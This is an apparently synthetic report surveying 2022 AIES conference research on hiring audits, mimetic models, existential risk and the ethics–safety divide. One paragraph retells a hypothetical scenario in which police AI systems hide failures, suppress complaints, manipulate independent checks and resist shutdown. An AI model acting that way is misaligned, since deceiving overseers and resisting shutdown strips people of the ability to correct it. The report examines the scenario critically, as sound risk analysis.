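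Conversation doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025) let people question an assistant about an AI system's advice instead of reading explanations on a dashboard. People who used the assistant understood the system better and trusted it more than those who used the dashboard, but both groups relied on it too much. Over-reliance was worse when a large language model ran the conversation. Explanations can still be useful for reasons that these experiments did not measure, such as letting a rejected applicant contest a decision.

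### Personality tests that depend on the file format

Some companies sell software that infers a job applicant's personality from a résumé or a social media profile. Alene Rhea, Kelsey Markey and colleagues (2022) audited two such products, Humantic AI and Crystal, in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring*. The team included computer scientists, a psychologist and the journalist Hilke Schellmann.

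They tested only whether the software gave the same answer when nothing relevant had changed, not whether personality predicts success at work or even whether personality traits are real. A consistent test can still measure nothing useful, like a bathroom scale that always reads 70 kilograms. But because an inconsistent test can't be valid, an outsider can show that a product fails without knowing anyone's true personality or seeing the code.

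Both products failed. Crystal often gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI linked documents to other information about applicants, often incorrectly, and kept the links. An applicant could therefore receive a score based partly on someone else's data, with no obvious way to find out.

The audit covered two products at a single point in time, and vendors can change their software whenever they like. It also tested stability, not discrimination, so a system that passed could still be unfair. But it is a good example of the third-party audits that Raji and colleagues wanted, and the team published its code so others could repeat the method.

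Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan and colleagues later used AI to infer personality traits from photographs of 96,000 business school graduates (*AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, 2025). The inferred traits predicted pay, seniority and career moves, so software of this kind may sometimes detect a pattern that employers would find useful. But that pattern may exist partly because employers already favour certain faces, and a hiring system that learned the pattern would continue the favouritism.

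Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues (2025), including Caliskan, presented *No Thoughts Just AI* at AIES in Madrid. The study tested the common safeguard of leaving the final decision to a person. It had 528 people choose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90 percent of the time. Real recruiters may behave differently, because the bias was simulated and the participants weren't choosing their own colleagues. Still, the results are strong evidence against relying on human review alone.

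### AI that imitates one person

Reid McIlroy-Young, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "mimetic models" for AI systems that simulate how a specific person decides and behaves. Their paper, *Mimetic Models*, offers a framework for thinking about the ethics of such systems in games, writing and art, but contains no experiment.

Some of the same researchers had worked on imitation in chess. In 2021, McIlroy-Young and others showed that a model could use 100 games to identify a player among thousands with 98 percent accuracy. If style is that distinctive, a model can also learn to copy it, and someone preparing for a match could practise against a copy of the opponent.

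The framework separates the target, whom the model imitates, from the operator, who runs it, and from anyone who interacts with it. These people can have opposing interests. In the chess case, the operator gains an advantage and the target loses one, even though the games were public. If a busy professional uses a model of herself to answer messages, she is both target and operator, and the person most at risk is the correspondent who thinks she wrote the reply. Consent rules that protect the target do not help this correspondent. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also distinguished mimetic models from recordings and other fixed imitations, because a mimetic model can respond to situations that its target never faced.

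The subject looked rather specialised in August 2022. Large language models soon made imitation much easier, because a developer could give a model information about someone instead of training a new one on thousands of games. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The resulting agents matched the participants' answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

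Tianyi Peng, George Gui and colleagues (2025) got less favorable results from a larger set of tests. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, they compared people with their AI copies in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between the two averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The copies' answers also varied less than real people's, and the copies were more accurate for educated, well-paid and politically moderate people.

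McIlroy-Young and colleagues were concerned with what a good imitation makes possible. These results shift the ethical problem somewhat, because a poor imitation can also harm its target if an employer or a pollster believes it. A person the model gets wrong may have more to complain about than someone it copies well.

### Best paper awards

AIES may not have given a best paper award in 2022. The programme guide lists no awards session or winner, and there is no awards page in the menu of the conference website, AIES's *Fifth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2022). An attendee from Unitary doesn't mention an award either.

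Two wider lists also include no AIES winner, but neither is good evidence that there wasn't one. ACM's *Conferences Best Paper Awards 2022* omits AIES, but it also omits FAccT, the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which gave two distinguished paper awards and two distinguished student paper awards that year, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the winners of the FAccT2022 distinguished paper awards* (2022). In *SIGAI Annual Report*, Das, Mattei and colleagues (2023) list prizewinning papers from several conferences between July 2022 and August 2023, with none from Oxford. But they also leave the Oxford meeting out of the conferences that SIGAI sponsored in that period, so they may have overlooked it.

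Universities tend to advertise such prizes. TU Delft's *Best student paper award at AIES 2023* records a prize for a paper on how developers use fairness toolkits, and ANU's *AIES 2023 Best Paper Award* records a runner-up. The lack of a similar notice for 2022 makes an award less likely but doesn't rule one out. Some of the Oxford papers have since become well known, but that isn't evidence that they won an award at the time.

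AIES announced four best papers at its opening ceremony in Madrid three years later, as reported in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AIES2025 best paper award winners!* (2025). One, by Manish Nagireddy and colleagues, was about large language models, which hardly featured at Keble. The team built guardrails, smaller models that check a language model's output for harmful text. Early versions did badly, mainly because they failed to distinguish using a biased statement from mentioning one, as a news report or a history lesson might. The team generated more than 300,000 contrasting examples to teach the difference, and the resulting detector performed competitively with a fraction of the computing power.

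Ting-an Lin and Linus Ta-Lun Huang won an award for a philosophical paper on AI systems that reinforce an oppressive idea of what is normal. They argue that a system can do this without demeaning anyone, and even while benefiting the group it helps to oppress. Jingjin Li and colleagues asked who should control recordings of stuttered speech. They interviewed advocates for people who stutter and surveyed people who stutter in the United States and China. Respondents in both countries wanted transparency, ongoing communication and strong privacy protection.

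The fourth winner, by Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues, reviewed nearly 800 measures that researchers use to evaluate the ethics of AI systems. Four members of the team were also among the runners-up in 2023. The team found that most measures concern only four principles (fairness, transparency, privacy and trust) and assess a model or its output, with little attention to how the parts of a system interact or where people experience harm. The Oxford papers have a similar imbalance, with 25 on fairness and bias and far fewer on what happens after an organisation starts using a system.

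## How far did the conference overlap with research on existential risk?

The overlap was small, and more of it came from Cambridge than from Oxford. Of the 77 contributed papers that dblp lists, two are about how AI could contribute to existential risk or to other effects lasting for centuries, and another is about how experts describe such dangers. Oxford was then one of the main centres of research on existential risk, but none of the chairs or invited speakers gave an affiliation with the institutes that did this research.

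### Oxford's institutes for this research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its researchers studied threats to humanity's survival, including engineered pandemics and AI systems that people might be unable to control. Like the Institute for Ethics in AI, it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, so it was shrinking by August 2022. It closed in April 2024.

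The Global Priorities Institute, also part of the philosophy faculty, used philosophy and economics to study how people can do the most good with limited resources. Much of its work was on longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. It closed in 2025.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside the Future of Humanity Institute and left the University of Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. It studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and trains newcomers through fellowships. Its office was still in the city of Oxford in August 2022 but has since moved to London. The AI Governance Initiative at the university's Oxford Martin School now works on similar questions.

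### Who at the conference had ties to them

At least two authors had past ties to these institutes. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University by 2022, had been affiliated with GovAI while it was still part of Oxford. She kept working with its researchers and in 2022 published a survey of machine learning researchers' forecasts with Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, and Markus Anderljung. Carolyn Ashurst had been a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute before moving to the Alan Turing Institute in London.

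Neither Zhang nor Ashurst presented work on existential risk at AIES. Zhang's paper was about automation and policy preferences, and Ashurst co-wrote the study of US marijuana enforcement with five others. Their careers suggest that researchers moved between the two fields, but not that the institutes took part in the conference.

Others had links to the wider field. Vincent Conitzer, one of the general chairs, had received a grant from the Future of Life Institute in 2015 to study how to build ethics into AI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who co-wrote a paper on making companies disclose harms, had trained at Berkeley with Stuart Russell, a leading advocate of research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

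Several Oxford authors worked in other departments, and their location alone doesn't establish a tie to the Future of Humanity Institute. Max Van Kleek and Reuben Binns, for instance, were computer scientists who co-wrote a paper on respect in the design of AI systems. The AIES programme guide lists no joint event with any of the three institutes. Neither does the events page of the Institute for Ethics in AI, though that page is short and may be incomplete.

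The institutes did have some intellectual influence. Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel, both of GovAI, commented on a draft of one of the two papers on long-term effects, which took its definition of the far future from a Global Priorities Institute paper. The other used a definition of existential risk by Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute.

### Effects that could last for centuries

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) reviewed research on how AI could change the world for many generations. Sam Clarke worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Jess Whittlestone at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), both at the University of Cambridge. Whittlestone later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank.

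The executive directors of the two Cambridge centres, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, won a best paper award at the first AIES conference, in 2018. In the paper, according to CSER, they assessed the dangers of describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage and discussed more collaborative ways to develop AI.

Clarke and Whittlestone were interested in four kinds of effect: changing the chance of a global catastrophe, changing the chance of human extinction, locking in some feature of the world for an extremely long time, and permanently changing how good the world is in some other way. They grouped the possible causes into five areas.

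| Area | How AI could help | How AI could harm | Their judgement in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | New medicines and energy sources | Easier development of dangerous pathogens | Very unclear |
| Cooperation and conflict | Better translation and more credible promises | Accidental escalation, weaker nuclear deterrence | Harm more likely on current trends |
| Power and inequality | Growth that reduces poverty | A small group gains lasting control | Greater concentration a real possibility |
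| Knowledge and problem solving | Early warnings and help with reasoning | Persuasion tools and loss of trust | More cause for concern than optimism |
| Humanity's values | Less wasteful competition, faster moral progress | AI systems with other goals take control | Either possible |

Their most detailed example, which builds on a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is about the police. A government trains AI systems to reduce reported crime because it has no good way to train them to reduce actual crime. Reported crime falls at first, and the government spends less on training human officers. As the systems become more capable, they find that hiding failures and suppressing complaints also lower reported crime. Eventually they resist being shut down, because human control would make reported crime rise again.

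The weakest step in the scenario is probably the assumption that nobody notices. Many countries already ask households whether they have been victims of crime, because police records are incomplete. A growing gap between the survey and the records would be a warning, at least until the AI systems could manipulate the survey too. The scenario therefore depends on AI becoming able to manipulate every independent check before anyone acts on one. Clarke and Whittlestone could fairly write that failures of this kind had so far been amusing anecdotes rather than disasters, but that description is no longer safe now that AI agents act on real computer systems.

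Their mostly gloomy judgements may partly reflect a focus on harms in the research they surveyed. They had particular trouble, for example, finding work on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way. They seem to have recognised the problem, as they encouraged others to study the possible benefits in more depth.

### Present-day AI as a risk factor

The next lightning talk that Tuesday morning was on *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022). Benjamin Bucknall was at Uppsala University and did the work as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam. Shiri Dori-Hacohen ran a laboratory at the University of Connecticut that studied threats to the information ecosystem.

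Most research on existential risk from AI had been about future systems at least as capable as people. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that existing AI could also matter, as an existential risk factor. Ord uses this term for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without necessarily being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could lead countries to build or use weapons that would.

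They drew a diagram of causal paths from AI to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, stable repressive regimes and uncontrolled advanced AI. One path runs from social media to pandemics:

1. Social media companies earn money from advertising, so they train recommendation systems to keep people's attention.
2. These systems favour emotionally charged posts, which increases polarisation and helps false information to spread.
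3. People lose trust in public institutions.
4. When a pandemic comes, fewer people accept quarantine, masks or vaccines.
5. The disease does more damage, and if it is dangerous enough the result could be an existential catastrophe.

The fourth step has some support from the Covid-19 pandemic, when false claims about vaccines spread widely online. Evidence for the second step is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant change in their polarisation. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change on X, moving hostile political posts down users' feeds, and found that those users felt slightly warmer towards the other party.

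The last step is the weakest. Covid-19 killed millions of people without threatening humanity's survival, and people might behave differently if a disease were much deadlier. The size of the effect also matters. If there were a 5 percent chance this century of a pandemic that could end civilisation, and online misinformation raised the chance of it doing so from 10 to 12 percent, misinformation would add 0.1 percentage points to existential risk. Recommendation systems would be responsible for only part of that. These numbers are invented, but an estimate of this kind is necessary because almost any harm to society makes a catastrophe very slightly more likely.

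Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accepted most of this. They gave no probabilities, called comparisons based on their diagram "speculative at best", and wanted others to add estimates. They also pointed out that even a small reduction in existential risk could be extremely valuable. This possibility is a reason to investigate the path, but it doesn't show that recommendation systems are a better target than, say, vaccine research or laboratory safety.

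They tentatively thought that AI's effect on rivalry between states deserved the most attention, since by their count it affected five of the six sources of risk they considered. An AI arms race could raise the chance of war, divert money and attention from other dangers, and tempt developers to neglect safety. They added that fear of a rival's progress could help start such a race, much as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned. They also described a path from AI to engineered pathogens, which they called speculative in 2022 but which has since become more plausible. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

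Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who spoke about structural injustice in the same session, later developed a similar idea. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can't recover from a shock.

### How experts define the danger

*From Coded Bias to Existential Threat*, an online poster at AIES by Hendrik Schopmans, examines how experts frame AI's dangers and how their claims to knowledge affect its governance. Schopmans was a doctoral researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. A profile of him from SCRIPTS, a Berlin research cluster, lists a master's degree in international relations at Oxford from 2014 to 2016, but this was well before the conference and doesn't tie him to the institutes.

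A related paper, Schopmans's *The Limits of Authoritative Knowledge*, sets out a theory of why expert disagreement matters. Schopmans argues that experts compete to have their descriptions of a problem accepted, and in doing so help create the problems that international organisations deal with. Experts on the climate can at least appeal to observations. An emerging technology is more uncertain, so experts may disagree about what it is, why it is a problem and what policy should do about it, and have no common language to settle the matter. Schopmans expected international organisations to act less decisively as a result, and used interviews with experts to examine how the European Commission had responded to competing views of AI.

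The EU's later record doesn't fit that expectation very well, since its AI Act came into force in August 2024 while experts still disagreed about nearly everything Schopmans mentioned. The law's contents fit the theory better. It regulates uses such as hiring and policing, where discrimination is a concern, and has separate rules for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Lawmakers seem to have included both descriptions of the danger.

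Schopmans (2026), in *The global governance of … what exactly?*, traces the history of these contests at the global level. He concludes that computer scientists, civil society groups and other experts helped decide what "AI" meant as something to govern, as well as advising on its governance.

### Do extreme risks distract from present harms?

In 2022, people who worked on AI's present harms were often on bad terms with people who worked on its extreme risks. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a talk that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave in November 2022, soon after joining OpenAI to work on safety. Aaronson said that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

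Critics of existential risk research mainly argue that attention and money are limited, and that devoting them to speculative disasters takes them from people whom AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups. Jecker (2024), a bioethicist at the University of Washington, made this case with colleagues in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, though they don't dismiss extreme risks altogether. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker says that assessments of nuclear weapons and climate change include current risks, and wants the same balance for AI. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the German group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, likewise take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme claims about superintelligence undermine effective governance.

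Some evidence suggests that talk of extreme risk changes what governments do. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that Britain changed its approach to AI governance in response to a perceived crisis and a supposed threat to humanity. This doesn't establish that people suffering present harms received less attention, because a government can take up a new problem without dropping an old one.

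More direct tests count against the distraction argument. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about present harms. Research output shows a similar pattern. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that, at the conferences it covers, safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent.

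These results don't settle the matter, because ethics might have grown as fast as safety if safety had attracted less money, and concern expressed in a survey doesn't show how funding is allocated. *Whose Safety?* also gives critics the more specific complaint that papers about racial harm grew only in line with ethics research and remained concentrated in venues where few safety papers appear.

Others think the two kinds of risk should be addressed together. Brauner and Chan, two safety researchers writing in *TIME*, argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of both Cambridge centres, argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk, and that limited resources are a reason to coordinate the work.

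A version of this view had already appeared at AIES in 2020, when Whittlestone and Carina Prunkl, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels for the two sides. The labels mix up how capable the AI is, how long its effects last, and how certain and extreme those effects are. Someone can worry about the lasting effects of a simple system, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did. Prunkl later moved to the Institute for Ethics in AI, so at least one person is documented as having worked in both of Oxford's communities.

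The case for combining AI ethics and existential risk research is strongest where one remedy serves both. When the two compete for the same money, the case is weaker, because a grant to study hiring software does little to prevent people from losing control of a much more capable system.

### How often the two fields work together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including AIES, and classified authors by the keywords in their papers. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if two groups of similar size mixed at random. The links between the fields depended on few people, and 5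 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of those links.

The keyword method slightly overstates the division between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller classified 51 percent of authors with at least two papers as mixed because they had used terms from both fields. Some of these authors may have used the other field's terms only in passing, but the middle group is clearly large.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected every AIES paper from 2018 to mid-2025, along with papers from the fairness conference FAccT and a similar number on safety, 3,555 in all. A language model scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field, ethics or safety, and how far it combined ideas from both. It classified 95.4 percent as disengaged. Only 59 papers included an attempt to connect the fields that took their disagreements seriously,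 and such attempts were more common in safety papers. Another 32 papers were openly hostile, which was more common in ethics papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores don't measure intent. A paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score even if, like the AIES paper on routes for rubbish lorries, it had no reason to. The 95.4 percent figure is therefore good evidence that the two fields are separate, but it only weakly supports the claim that they are hostile to each other.

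They recommend starting with problems the fields already share, such as transparency and weak governance. A good example is access for outside auditors, which Raji and colleagues wanted so that outsiders could expose discrimination and other harms. Bucknall, who later worked with GovAI and the Oxford Martin School, published a 2023 study with Robert Trager on the access outside researchers need to examine the most advanced AI models.
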